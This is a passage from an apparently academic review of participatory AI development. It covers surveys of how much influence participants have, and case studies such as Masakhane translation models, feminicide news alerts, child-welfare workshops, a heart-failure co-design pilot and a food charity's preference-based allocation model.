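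Corbett and colleagues also found that the wording of many papers makes it hard to tell how much power the participants had. For example, "We worked with nurses to set the threshold" could mean that the nurses chose 0.95, or that an engineer chose it after talking with them. Surveys of published projects depend on such sentences. Researchers who call their work participatory have more reason to overstate the participants' influence than to understate it, so the true figures may be lower than the published ones.

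Both studies describe the field as it stood in 2023. Magana Arango and Shilton, in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, assembled a broader collection of 95 projects from 2017 to 2024 by searching the web and YouTube as well as academic papers, in English and Spanish. They found examples of participation at nearly every stage of development. In one, clinicians checked how well a deep-learning model recognised known cases of sepsis, and the developers adjusted the model in response. They found the clearest gap in work on how people's instructions shape the output of large language models, where there was little organised participation. Most projects borrowed their methods from earlier participatory design, "without significant innovation tailored to AI's unique challenges".

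Magana Arango and Shilton stopped searching once further finds added no new regions, theories or methods. Their collection therefore shows the range of what people have tried, but it is a poor guide to how common each approach is. Some records also disappeared while they worked. Colombia's AI policy website, for instance, went offline after a change of government.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), the most recent count, starts from those 95 projects and adds others. It catalogues 131 projects and records the stages at which each one documents participation. Problem formulation was the most common, with 85 projects, followed by governance with 72 and evaluation with 57. Participants helped with data collection in 37. Fewer projects document participation in training a model (16) or developing one (9).

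Participants had influence over a system's purpose in 10 per cent of the projects surveyed by Delgado and colleagues in 2023 and 65 per cent of those surveyed by Mushkani in 2026. The difference comes largely, and perhaps entirely, from how the two surveys selected projects. Delgado and colleagues accepted any paper that reported using participatory techniques to design an AI system. Mushkani admitted a project only if its documents described a way for affected people or frontline staff to influence decisions, and left out projects that merely tested a product on users. This rule was still broad enough to admit a city's public register of its algorithms if it had documented oversight, though a feedback form on such a register gives residents much less influence than a seat on the project. Mushkani warns against treating the results as estimates of how common participation is.

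The figures for participation in building the model are much closer together. Between 16 and 25 of Mushkani's projects, or 12 to 19 per cent, involved participants in training or development. The number is a range because a project can appear under both. Delgado and colleagues, using slightly different categories, found 10 per cent. Few projects let participants influence the model, even among those selected because participants could influence something.

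The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Kenya account for 71 of the 131 projects in the catalogue, partly because the searches were mainly in English and German. The searches would almost certainly have missed a village cooperative that kept its records on paper in Bengali.

### Who gets an invitation

In *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) examined how 37 AI projects recruited participants. They also interviewed five researchers with experience of recruiting. Many of the projects came from earlier reviews, including the one by Delgado and colleagues, so the two studies overlap in the projects they cover.

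Researchers usually initiated contact with participants. They tended to recruit people who would use the system's output to make decisions, or who would produce or label its data. People affected by those decisions were easier to leave out. One team designing a tool for healthcare workers did not recruit patients, whose relationship to the system was less direct. Many papers included so little detail about recruitment that Kim and colleagues could not classify how it was done.

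Most teams went through an organisation, such as a charity or an advocacy group, and all five interviewees relied heavily on people they already knew. Approaching strangers worked less well, and one interviewee described a colleague who had emailed dozens of local non-profits without starting a successful collaboration. A charity that the community already trusts can also handle practical matters that a computer scientist knows little about. But this route favours people who belong to an organisation, and organisations with enough staff to answer emails from a university. If the hospital recruited through a patients' association, it would probably meet people with long-standing illnesses and firm opinions, and miss people who live alone and have never joined a group.

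One interviewee had left out a whole group of people because getting approval, including from the university's ethics board, might have added years to the study. The researcher later thought that even a small, biased sample of that group would have been better than none. Others described career pressures, since a partnership with a charity takes a long time and may not need the technical skills on which an academic's reputation depends. Money was also short, particularly for maintaining a system after the research had ended.

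That shortage may help explain the most discouraging finding. Three of the five interviewees said that algorithms they had made for non-profit partners were no longer in use after the hand-over. The researchers had often moved to other universities, and some partners had changed how they collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete. Some partners still benefited from the collaboration. One received help with administrative work even though it chose not to use the algorithm day to day, and others gained funding or better ways of collecting data. Five interviews, four of them with academics whom the team mostly knew already, cannot show how common such outcomes are, but they suggest that a published project with good participation may produce nothing that is still in use a few years later, which a survey of papers would not show.

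### What companies are asked to do and what they do

Academic papers describe only a small part of AI development. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared the advice given to companies with what practitioners reported doing. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the United Nations, the European Commission and Amnesty International, but excluded guidance written by companies. They grouped the documents' reasons for involving stakeholders into five aims. They then surveyed 130 people who said they worked on AI, mostly about one specific system each person had helped to build, and interviewed ten of them for about an hour or more.

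| Aim in the guidance | Organisations naming it (of 29) | Related answers from the 130 practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| Shift decision-making power towards affected people | 26 | 11% gave this as a reason for involving anyone |
| Understand the setting in which the system will work | 26 | 58% involved typical end users, 23% outside experts in the field |
| Foresee risks | 22 | 52% wanted to understand stakeholders' concerns, 28% to meet legal requirements |
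| Build public understanding and trust | 16 | 14% gave public trust as a reason |
| Allow public scrutiny | 15 | 5% used any method that involved the public |

The practitioners mostly wanted to make a product that customers would buy and find easy to use. Their favourite methods were prototype testing (42 per cent) and usability testing (41 per cent), which usually come after the main decisions. When asked who decided whom to involve, 44 per cent named the developers, 35 per cent senior executives and 35 per cent the company's lawyers. Only 9 per cent named user-experience researchers, whom many academic teams rely on as mediators.

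The gap was widest for people who are neither customers nor users. Of 130 respondents, about 28 per cent (36) said their system affected the general public, but only 4 per cent (5) had involved it. Even if all five worked on systems that affected the public, at least six in seven of the teams with such systems did not involve it. For affected people who do not use the system, the figures were 32 and 11 per cent, so by the same reasoning about two-thirds or more of the teams whose systems affected them did not involve them.

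Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group when their system affected it. They found no statistically significant difference and concluded that affected people without commercial importance are rarely involved, even when a team expects an impact on them. The low percentages support that conclusion, but the test adds little, at least for the public, because only five teams involved the public. If 3 of the 36 teams whose systems affected the public had involved it, and 2 of the other 94, involvement would be about four times as common where the public was affected, yet the difference would still not be significant in a standard test.

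The sample may also skew the results. Of the 130 respondents, 99 came through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer research surveys. Prolific could not filter for people who develop AI, so the researchers selected people with related skills such as coding and relied on their answers to screening questions. Respondents were mostly men and mostly based in Britain. Kallina and colleagues suspect that the survey attracted people interested in stakeholder involvement, in which case ordinary practice would be worse than the results indicate. But a paid panel may also include people on the fringes of AI work who do not know whom their company consulted, which could make involvement look rarer than it is.

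The ten interviews give a better idea of how commercial pressure works. None of the interviewees had set a system's objective together with its users or others it would affect. Nearly all said that their own management or the customer's had set the objective, and only three had used outside opinion to check whether it was worth pursuing. Eight said that what stakeholders wanted could conflict with the company's commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management cared about bad publicity. The same person reported pressure to "try and get the answers that we want" from research with stakeholders.

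Companies that develop AI models commercially have called for more public participation. Some have hired staff to organise it, according to *Going public* (Groves, 2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. An academic paper from the same research, also titled *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), draws on interviews with practitioners about what happens inside these companies. The practitioners saw participation as a way to make AI benefit society, but it was expensive, scattered across separate teams and hard to plan without knowing how the AI would be used. Some worried about exploiting the people they invited, and companies had no incentive to be open about what they were doing. Groves and colleagues conclude that these piecemeal efforts gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the companies.

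Kallina and colleagues point out that their interviewees favoured participation but had few examples of it to report. The lack of a clear context is a particular problem for general-purpose models. A team making a hospital discharge tool knows that it should talk to patients, but a company training a language model for thousands of customers cannot easily identify whom to consult.

### Turning conversation into data

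Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, looked for projects that had gone well and interviewed 18 "participation brokers", people who recruit participants and turn their contributions into something a machine-learning team can use. They started with authors from a 2020 workshop on participatory machine learning, who then recommended others. Ten worked in universities, five in civil society, two in industry and one in government. Half of the projects were in the United States, and the rest included work in South Asia, Africa and Latin America.

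The brokers usually found model development the hardest stage to open to participants. Some said outsiders would need a lot of support to follow it and that few reliable tools existed to help them. Others doubted that involving participants at this stage was worth the effort. One argued that "once you have labelled data, you are most of the way there", and another preferred to bring people in when there was a finished model to evaluate, since it could be changed quickly in response to their feedback.

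This argument is partly right. Patients and nurses would have influenced the hospital's model more by agreeing on what a safe discharge means and labelling the old cases accordingly than by choosing between two kinds of neural network. But the argument fails for the objective and the threshold, because labelled records do not determine them. Someone who sees only the finished model may never learn that these were choices.

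Collecting and labelling data was also difficult, because participants came with stories and complaints while the engineers needed entries in a fixed format. One project asked people to photograph objects in various places and kinds of light. Its broker found that the pictures were useless unless participants understood how the system learned. In other projects, people grew frustrated when a conversation about their problems narrowed to sorting labels into categories, which the brokers or data scientists had usually chosen beforehand.

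Cooper and Zafiroglu see two main obstacles to collaboration. One is the unequal power of the people involved. The other is the conflict between untidy, situated knowledge and tidy data. For example, a nurse might say of a patient, "He could go home, but only if his sister is back from holiday." To train the discharge model, someone has to record that as safe or unsafe. The team could add a feature for whether a relative is available, but ward staff would then have to collect it for every patient.

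Several brokers showed participants a working model early on, because few people could picture what machine learning might do for them until they had seen an example. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn, however, that people who have just watched a model work may be less likely to ask whether they need one.

Even in these relatively successful projects, indirectly affected people seldom took part. One broker said that the field was nowhere near involving patients in developing algorithms and that greater transparency was the most one could hope for at present. The same broker added that "innovation is not a consensus-building process". Another asked whether someone who only consumes a product needs to be included at all, though patients do more than consume a discharge recommendation.

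Some projects in the Global South gave local experts more definite power, letting them test a model that outsiders had helped to build and decide whether it was good enough to use. A broker there questioned the assumption that a participatory model has to fit its setting perfectly. The broker thought the important question was who got to decide that the model was good enough. That decision requires local knowledge and very little mathematics.

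### Technology, money or incentives

Participants therefore rarely influence models in nearly every collection of projects, and practitioners blame the technology, the cost and the incentives. These surveys cannot separate the effects of the three, because nobody compared similar projects that differed in only one of them. The results still rule out some simple explanations.

The interviews with company staff suggest that so few projects let people discuss a system's purpose because managers had already chosen the objective. The difficulty of the mathematics cannot be the main reason, because people can discuss a system's purpose without following its calculations. Some technical knowledge does help, since several brokers found that people who have no idea what machine learning can do struggle to suggest uses for it.

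Technology is a more plausible explanation for the lack of participation in building the model itself. The projects Mushkani studied often involved people in formulating the problem and in governance, but few involved them in training or development, so a general unwillingness to share decisions is unlikely to be the only cause. Delgado and colleagues' category is still too broad to isolate the effect of technical difficulty, because it combines features, objectives and thresholds, and choosing a loss function takes far more expertise than debating a threshold. A survey that counted these decisions separately would better test whether the mathematics keeps people out.

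Commercial motives cannot explain everything either, because university projects also gave participants little influence. Academics have their own incentives, such as the need to publish, that can produce the same result. Lack of money is a real constraint for a researcher working with a small charity, but it is a less convincing excuse for a large technology company, which can choose what it spends money on.

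None of these surveys compares AI projects with ordinary software projects. User-centred design has concentrated on customers and interfaces for decades, and the Illinois library project ran into a similar limit in the 1990s. If participants in conventional software projects influence the core of the system just as rarely, AI has little to do with the problem.

The explanations also come from the people who ran the projects, and blaming a budget is more comfortable than admitting a reluctance to give up control. One interviewee told Delgado and colleagues that full participation would mean participants coming to the office and making every decision, leaving them no life of their own. Delgado and colleagues call this a straw man that helps justify a diluted form of participation. Participants might have explained their limited say differently, but the researchers in these interview studies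 did not ask them.

### Whether a little participation is better than none

Several of the researchers whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed defended limited participation. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours, but argued that this was better than nothing and that getting 80 per cent closer to a goal was a win. Another intended to do whatever was possible, however rough and messy. This attitude is reasonable in their position. If a hospital is going to install a tool anyway, two hours with patients may reveal that the discharge letter frightens people, and someone can rewrite it.

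Delgado and colleagues reply that participation can do harm. A project may take people's time and knowledge and give them nothing back. It may strengthen whoever already dominates a community, or use up the chance for a more serious process. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, worry that participation can hide unequal power and so make exploitation easier. They quote Arnstein's verdict that participation without redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless".

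Practitioners and their critics disagree partly because they use different comparisons. Practitioners compare a short workshop with no workshop, while critics compare it with what people might otherwise have demanded, so both can be right about the same two-hour session. The patients' session improves the letter, for example, but when a family complains a year later that the threshold is too low, the hospital answers that it consulted patients. That answer makes the complaint harder to press, even though nobody asked the patients about the threshold.

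*Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) argues that meaningful participation requires people to be informed, to consent and to have agency, whether or not they use the system themselves. The patients at the workshop may well have been informed and given their consent, but they had some agency over the letter and none over the threshold.

There is little direct evidence for either position. None of the surveys measured whether people were better or worse off after a brief consultation. The best indication of harm comes from the recruitment study by Kim and colleagues. Community groups had told researchers that they would not accept people who collect their data and leave. One interviewee said that the university's past treatment of a community affects every new approach to it, and suspected that some groups refuse because they distrust such institutions. A bad project can thus make recruitment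 harder for the next team, and the first team never sees this effect.

Delgado and colleagues recommend that each project specify how much say participants will have, and over which decisions. For a two-hour session, this would take a sentence or two in the invitation. The hospital could write that patients will help revise the letter and that doctors and managers have already set the threshold. Some patients would then stay home, and others might come to ask about the threshold.

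## Field projects where participants shaped the data or the purpose

In a few projects, participants influenced more than the interface. Speakers of African languages trained and tested their own translation models, and activists who record killings of women changed what a news classifier looked for. In child welfare, job placement and heart medicine, participants questioned the purpose of a predictive tool. So far, only the language speakers and the activists are known to have changed a model.

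### Translation models made by speakers of the languages

Africa has more than 2,100 living languages, but in 2020 most had almost no text that a computer could learn from. Igbo, with 27 million speakers, had fewer than 1,500 Wikipedia articles, and Luo, with four million, had none. Few African researchers worked on the problem. Of the 2,695 affiliations at the five main language-technology conferences in 2018, five were African. Researchers elsewhere could train a translation model on whatever text they found, but usually could not read its output.

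People at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine-learning school, founded Masakhane in 2019. *Masakhane* (2020) describes it as a continent-wide research effort that works online and shares its code. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 400 people from at least 20 countries joined within about a year. Members needed no qualifications and had no fixed roles. Someone who joined because she wanted teaching materials in her own language could follow a tutorial and end up training a model. The tutorials ran on Google Colab, which provides computing power through a web browser, so members did not need expensive machines. Members voted on the agendas of their weekly meetings and shared the notes with anyone who missed one.

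Members also chose the languages. Thirty-three of them contributed 46 benchmarks, each a trained model and its score on a set of test sentences, which later researchers can try to beat. Most of the models translate from English into one of 39 African languages. Some members also made new data. A group of Nigerians translated their own writing, including religious stories and undergraduate theses, into Igbo and Yoruba. A Namibian member held sessions at which Damara speakers collected and translated phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers. A translator at South Africa's parliament helped a technologist get records that were officially public but hard to reach.

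Most of the models nevertheless learned from JW300, a collection of texts translated by missionaries. The test sentences came from the same collection, so a good score might mean only that a model could handle religious prose. To test the models on other kinds of text, 11 members corrected 707 machine translations of sentences from a COVID-19 questionnaire and TED talks. They did this in ten days, often with help from family and friends. Nekoto and colleagues then compared each machine translation with its corrected version using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how many short sequences of words two texts share.

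| Language | Training examples | Score on religious texts | Score on COVID-19 questions | Score on TED talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dendi | 7,000 | 22 | 0.3 | – |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 20,000 | 23 | 3 | 10 |
| Fon | 28,000 | 31 | 15 | – |
| Luo | 136,000 | 34 | – | 8 |
| Hausa | 334,000 | 41 | 27 | 20 |
| Igbo | 414,000 | 35 | 12 | 34 |
| Yoruba | 415,000 | 39 | 86 | 49 |
| Shona | 712,000 | 31 | 31 | – |
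| Swahili | 876,000 | 49 | – | 60 |

The Dendi model was useless outside religious texts. Its evaluator made about 11 edits for every ten words. Nekoto and colleagues conclude that the benchmark scores generally overstated quality, except for Yoruba, but their figures show that Shona and Swahili did not get worse either. These three languages had the most training data, although Igbo had almost exactly as much as Yoruba.

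The models also score higher against a corrected translation than they would against one written from scratch, because the corrected version keeps much of the machine's wording. The real drop in the other six languages was therefore probably larger, and the rise in Yoruba and Swahili may not be real. Only Hausa had two evaluators, whose results agreed moderately (a rank correlation of 0.56), so a lenient evaluator could account for part of the high Yoruba score.

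Even a rough check by speakers was much better than none. In Igbo, for example, the training data mixed several dialects but the evaluator had to settle on one, a problem that an automatic score on sentences from the same mixture would not have revealed. Evaluators also had to decide whether to borrow English words for technical terms such as "data", and checked news websites in their languages to see what journalists did.

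Masakhane comes close to what Delgado and colleagues call ownership, since members set the agenda and do the work. They had the most influence over languages, data and tests. The tutorials supplied a standard type of model, and nothing suggests that members debated its objective. Recruitment through a machine-learning school, universities and Twitter also favoured people who already had some interest in computing. A Luo speaker without internet access could benefit from a translation model but had no practical way to help make one.

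### Deciding what counts as a feminicide

Feminicide is the killing of women and girls because of their gender. Many activists prefer this term to "femicide" because it also draws attention to the state's failure to prevent such killings. Official figures are often incomplete, so activists compile their own from news reports. Queen Mary University of London's *Data activism against feminicide* counts more than 180 initiatives worldwide that produce data on gender-related violence. The work is slow and distressing because, as *The revolution shall not be automated* explains, activists have to read a great deal of violent material, much of it irrelevant, to find the cases they want.

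The Data Against Feminicide project set out to reduce that reading. One of its three leaders, Helena Suárez Val, records feminicides in Uruguay herself. Dogan (2022), in *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection*, reports that the team first interviewed ten activist groups and then worked most closely with two. Together they planned a browser extension that highlights names, dates and places in an article, and an email service that sends activists news stories likely to report a feminicide.

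The researchers and one partner group picked out examples of relevant and irrelevant articles, and other groups sent more. The team used these to train a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of model. It converts features of an article's text, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, into a probability that the article is relevant:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ))

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. On 74 articles held back for testing, the model classified 81 per cent correctly and found 93 per cent of the relevant ones.

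The system keeps a story if *p* is above a threshold, normally 0.75. By the reasoning behind the hospital's threshold, that value makes sense if a useless alert does three times as much harm as a missed story. That ratio may be reasonable even for people who want a complete record, because each useless alert is one more violent article to read, and a missed story matters less when other newspapers cover the same killing. The probabilities are also likely to be too high if the training articles included a larger share of relevant stories than the daily news does, which would be another reason for a high threshold.

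Seven groups tried the tools for eight weeks in spring 2021. Four of them, three in Latin America and one in the United States, recorded all feminicides in their area. They found several cases a week through the alerts, including some they would otherwise have missed. The other three, all in the United States, recorded killings of Black women, killings of Black women by police, and missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls. They sometimes received nothing useful, or so many irrelevant stories that the alerts slowed their work. Each week the groups rated, from 1 to 5, whether the tools had made their work easier or less taxing. The four groups recording all feminicides gave an average rating of 3.86, while the other three gave average ratings between 2.55 and 2.83.

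Dogan suggests several causes. The training articles may have included too few about Black and Indigenous women, journalists write about these victims differently, and many of their deaths never reach the news. Groups with a narrower focus would also have received a smaller share of relevant stories. If 15,000 stories a day match a search, 50 of them report a feminicide, and the model keeps all 50 along with 1 per cent of the rest, it will send about 200 stories. A group that records every feminicide can use one in four, but a group that records only killings of Indigenous women might find two among the 200.

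The researchers responded by changing the labels, the models and the tests. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, a 2022 paper by Suresh and colleagues, describes repeated rounds of labelling that focused on the model's weaknesses and reopened the question of who counts as a victim of feminicide. A single yes-or-no label was no longer enough. To find police killings of women, for example, the team combined two models, one trained on all the articles to recognise police violence and the other trained only on articles about police violence to separate feminicides from other cases. Because a story could now be relevant to one group but not another, Suresh and colleagues assessed relevance in each group's own context, using activists' judgements as well as numerical scores.

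*News as Data for Activists*, by Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues, reports that in early evaluations a much larger share of the stories from the specialised models was relevant. This shows that activists' categories can improve a model, but it does not isolate the effect of participation, because the team changed the data and the design of the models at the same time. The first version was also co-designed but served three of the seven groups badly. The activists who supplied the early examples could not represent everyone who records killings of women.

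Some of the remaining problems lie outside the model, so more training would not solve them. Articles often omit a victim's race or misgender trans women, so the information a classifier would need is missing. Some Black and Indigenous outlets publish on Facebook or as PDF files, which the system cannot collect.

### Asking whether to predict at all

Families under investigation by child protection services have less reason to welcome an algorithm than the activists, who already wanted help finding news stories. Several American agencies use models that estimate from government records how likely a child is to be in danger, and staff see the score when they decide whether to investigate.

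Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked 35 people with experience of the child welfare system whether agencies should use predictive models at all. Fourteen participants were parents whom the system had affected. Others worked for agencies, and some had both kinds of experience. They met in seven online workshops of about 90 minutes, two of which included only parents. The researchers explained how the models work, led a discussion about what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, and asked everyone to write at least four ideas for changing the models or the system.

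In a survey, 19 of 32 respondents disagreed that the current models would improve outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust the agencies to make unbiased decisions. Both parents and staff said that the system punished families who needed help. Several also argued that the models measured the wrong thing. One participant with 31 years in the system said that if a family has had six cases, the agency has failed to help it six times, which would mean that the records describe the agency at least as much as the parents.

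Participants suggested using the data to evaluate agencies, caseworkers and foster homes. Two proposed a tool for teachers and others who are legally required to report suspected abuse. It would tell them when a report was unnecessary and which service might help the family instead. Some would have accepted predictions that directed money or childcare to families, but others feared that any such service would bring more surveillance. Many of their ideas needed no model, such as smaller caseloads, better training, and giving families the money that agencies would have spent on software. Developers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had received more than a million dollars for one such system.

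The participants did not all agree. One thought that models could reduce individual bias while larger reforms were under way. Two wanted to abolish the child welfare system but keep the predictive tools, while one parent wanted the reverse. Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use these models at all, a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The workshops show that many people with first-hand experience distrust the models and have serious alternatives, but the study did not test whether children or families fare worse when an agency uses one of the models.

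First-hand experience does not settle every technical question. Ten participants wanted the models to ignore demographic details and postcodes, because it seemed unfair to judge parents by their neighbours. Stapleton and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier research recommends the opposite, since a model that includes demographic information can sometimes correct for disparities. A fair process would let participants decide which disparities are unacceptable, then show them how including or removing postcodes changes those disparities.

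Stapleton and colleagues could ask such basic questions because they worked independently of any agency. For the same reason, as they admit, agencies "have no reason to listen" to the answers. Brown and colleagues had earlier held workshops in partnership with an agency that was developing a model. Their participants discussed particular design choices, and somebody was more likely to act on their views. Parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, had more power than either group. They organised against an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system, and they blocked it.

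*Shifting Concepts of Value* (2020), by Holten Møller and colleagues, examined the design of decision support for job placement in Denmark, where participants also considered more than prediction. An employment office might correctly predict that a man will still be out of work in a year, but his caseworker cannot tell from the score whether he needs a course, a doctor or a bus route. A more accurate prediction will do little for him if the office cannot offer any of these.

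### A heart-failure tool for patients

The most recent case resembles the hypothetical hospital's discharge tool. A European project is developing a model to predict cardiovascular risk. Tools of this kind may help doctors decide whether an emergency department patient can safely go home. Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues (2026) invited 11 people living with heart failure to help design the model, as they report in *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design*.

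The patients prepared with an online course and a webinar about AI, then met for two days. In five sessions they worked through activities based on published principles for trustworthy AI, and at the end they designed their own ideal tool. At first they reacted to what the experts had made, as they were used to doing in research projects. Once they felt free to design, they went much further. Two groups working separately produced similar designs.

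The project had planned a tool for clinicians, but the patients in both groups designed one for themselves. They wanted it to consider the whole person as well as the clinical measurements from the emergency. They asked for the risk to be described in words instead of a number, with clear next steps. Patients would choose how much explanation to see. Because the prediction concerned their own risk of dying, they also included emotional safeguards. They wanted the model to give no prediction when it could not make a reliable one.

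Like the factory workers who turned down augmented-reality glasses, the patients objected to the form of the product, but several of their requests would also change the model. To consider the whole person, the model would need new input data, which somebody would have to collect for past patients or start recording now. Designers could mostly handle the wording, explanations and emotional safeguards in the interface.

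Withholding unreliable predictions sounds simple, but developers could interpret it in two ways. A prediction may be unreliable because the case is a close call. Take the hospital's figures again, where *H* is the harm of an unsafe discharge, *K* the harm of a needless night and *p* the probability that going home is safe. Let *W* be the harm of leaving the doctor and patient without a prediction. Withholding is the best choice when

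*W* < (1 − *p*)*H* and *W* < *pK*.

If *H* is nine needless nights and *W* is half a night, the tool should give no advice when *p* is between 0.50 and about 0.94. If *W* is 0.9 of a night or more, the tool should always give advice. Patients could reasonably debate how bad it is to get no answer.

A prediction may also be unreliable because the model was trained on data from few similar patients. It might give a young woman with a rare heart condition a score of 0.97 based on records mostly of elderly men. The formula above would let that score through because it assumes that *p* is correct, so developers would need a separate check on how closely she resembles the patients in the data. This check would protect her from false reassurance, but it would also withhold predictions most often from groups already missing from the records. The hospital would have to watch for this and collect better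 data about those groups.

None of these requests is known to have changed the model. In August 2026 Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues wrote only that the designs would "now feed back" into the project. The patients pointed out that one workshop was not enough and that funding and rules often keep patients' ideas out of the finished product. More than 200 people took part in the first two years of a heart-failure project that the European Society of Cardiology describes. Patients and clinicians at five sites then commented on a first version of the risk tool, especially its visual design.

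The agreement between the two groups is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. All the patients had taken the same course and worked from the same principles, so they may have learned some of the same answers. People who can manage two days of workshops are probably healthier than many emergency patients, and volunteers may want more information than others do. Emergency doctors may still need the number. The pilot does show that 11 patients could produce specific requirements for a model after modest preparation, which is more than many practitioners in the surveys thought feasible.

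### Which systems are still in use

Only the feminicide alerts have a documented history of regular use. By about 2022, Bhargava and colleagues had helped 26 groups set up almost 100 searches, which together processed around 100,000 news stories a day. For Women Count USA, the system searched more than 10,000 American sources and kept about 140 of the roughly 15,000 stories that matched each day. It then grouped reports of the same killing so that activists did not have to read them all. The group's founder, Dawn Wilcox, reported finding 38 cases in one week from sources she had never seen before.

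The service also depended on Media Cloud, an academic news archive that supplied many of the stories. Media Cloud had serious technical problems in late 2021 and early 2022. The alerts delivered nothing for more than three months, and use fell. The universities' researchers own the servers and maintain the system, and Bhargava and colleagues say its long-term ownership and governance remain unresolved.

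Ars Electronica reports that since 2023 the project has run labelling workshops and pilots with five Brazilian human rights organisations and started work on a Swahili model with Femicide Count Kenya. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Data Against Feminicide* listed the project as active in October 2025, and Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Data Against Feminicide* (2025) described it in the present tense a month later. These entries concern the project as a whole, so they are weak evidence that activists still rely on the alerts. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) extends the collaboration to a new problem, how journalists report feminicide. Researchers and activists are labelling news coverage in several languages and hope to build tools that help journalists report it responsibly.

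Masakhane published its models, code and test results for anyone to use, but Nekoto and colleagues do not report how many people used the translations. The child-welfare workshops and the heart-failure pilot produced proposals, so there is no system to keep in use.

The alerts have lasted longer than the algorithms that Kim and colleagues' interviewees handed over to charities. One likely reason is that the researchers never handed over the alerts, but this also leaves activists dependent on a university team's funding and interest.

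### What the successful projects had in common

Small scale, a familiar community, a shared goal and control of the data could all explain why some participants managed to change a model.

| Project | Participants | What they influenced | Effect on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masakhane | More than 400 people | Languages, data, evaluation | They trained the models themselves |
| Feminicide alerts | 7 groups in the pilot, later 26 | Purpose, labels, tests | Researchers built specialised models |
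| Child-welfare workshops | 35 people | Proposals about purpose | None |
| Heart-failure pilot | 11 patients | Proposals about purpose, inputs and output | None reported by August 2026 |

The two largest projects changed models and the two smallest have not been shown to, so small scale cannot explain which projects succeeded in doing so. But both large projects divided the work into small pieces. One Masakhane member could look after one language, and each activist group could have its own search and sometimes its own model. This fits Sloane and colleagues' argument that participation has to start again in each new place. The feminicide team started again in Brazil and Kenya, with new workshops and a new language, which took years and made no profit.

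Working with a familiar community helped the feminicide project, whose leaders included an activist. Masakhane began with a few people at a school and found many of its other participants through social media, so a project does not need an existing community. Having one also does not guarantee influence. Stapleton and colleagues recruited many of the parents in their workshops through an organisation the parents already belonged to, but the workshops had no influence over any agency.

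A shared goal fits the cases better. Everyone in Masakhane wanted better translation, and the activists and researchers both wanted fuller records of killings. Parents and child protection agencies, by contrast, disagree about what the agencies should do. No method of labelling data can resolve that disagreement, and a project that needed everyone's consent might never have produced a model. Still, a broad goal can hide important differences, as the three groups in the feminicide pilot discovered.

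Control of the data needs a more careful definition, because the two successful projects did not own most of their raw material, whereas a Māori organisation owns its speech recordings. Masakhane relied on missionary texts and the activists on newspapers, but both could decide what to collect, how to label it and when to train a new model. In child welfare, the agency holds the records and chooses the software. The patients in the heart-failure pilot depended on developers to take up their designs. Being able to have a model retrained therefore seems to matter more than legally owning the data, at least while the sources remain available.

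That ability was practical because the models were small. The feminicide team trained each of its standard classifiers on about 400 labelled articles, and Masakhane's members could train a translation model through a web browser. If the activists' categories had required retraining a general-purpose model, the researchers could not have responded so quickly. Neither project had to sell anything, so nobody had to weigh the participants' wishes against a customer's.

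Four cases are too few to show which of these conditions was decisive. The two projects that changed models both had a shared goal, the power to retrain, cheap models and no customers. The cases are also well known partly because they went well or produced striking ideas, and the people who ran them wrote the accounts. Similar projects may have had the same advantages and failed without publishing anything.

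Nekoto and colleagues invite readers to treat Masakhane as an experiment, but they judge it by the number and variety of its participants, languages and results, without a second project for comparison. Its success shows that speakers can build and evaluate models for dozens of languages, but not that participation made those models better, since members also had mentors, free computing and a grant from Google.

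It would be fairly easy to test directly whether activists' labels make the feminicide alerts more useful. Researchers and activists could separately label the same few hundred articles, and the researchers could then train two models that differed only in whose labels they used. Each activist group would receive a mixture of stories from both models, without knowing which model had chosen each story, and mark the ones it could use.

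## Experiments that turn people's preferences into a model

The activists and translators changed their models by supplying examples and checking the results, which took a great deal of joint work. Preference elicitation is a more direct way to get people's judgement into a model. Researchers collect choices or rankings and fit a model to them, so nobody has to turn stories and complaints into entries in a fixed format. The results are easier to measure than those of a workshop, but participants can answer only the questions that someone chose to ask.

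### A food charity's 23 models

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects food that shops and canteens can no longer use. When a donor calls, a dispatcher picks one of several hundred organisations, such as food pantries and shelters, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would reduce the workload and spread the food more fairly, but its staff were unsure how to balance need against driving distance.

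*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes how the researchers let the people involved settle that balance. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had already proposed the underlying idea of learning a model of each voter and combining the models' votes. Over a year, the *WeBuildAI* researchers worked with three employees of the charity, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple who answered together as one) and six donors.

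They first chose which factors should count when comparing recipients. They picked those that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed. These included travel time, the poverty rate and typical income of the area, the number of people the organisation served, and the time since its last donation.

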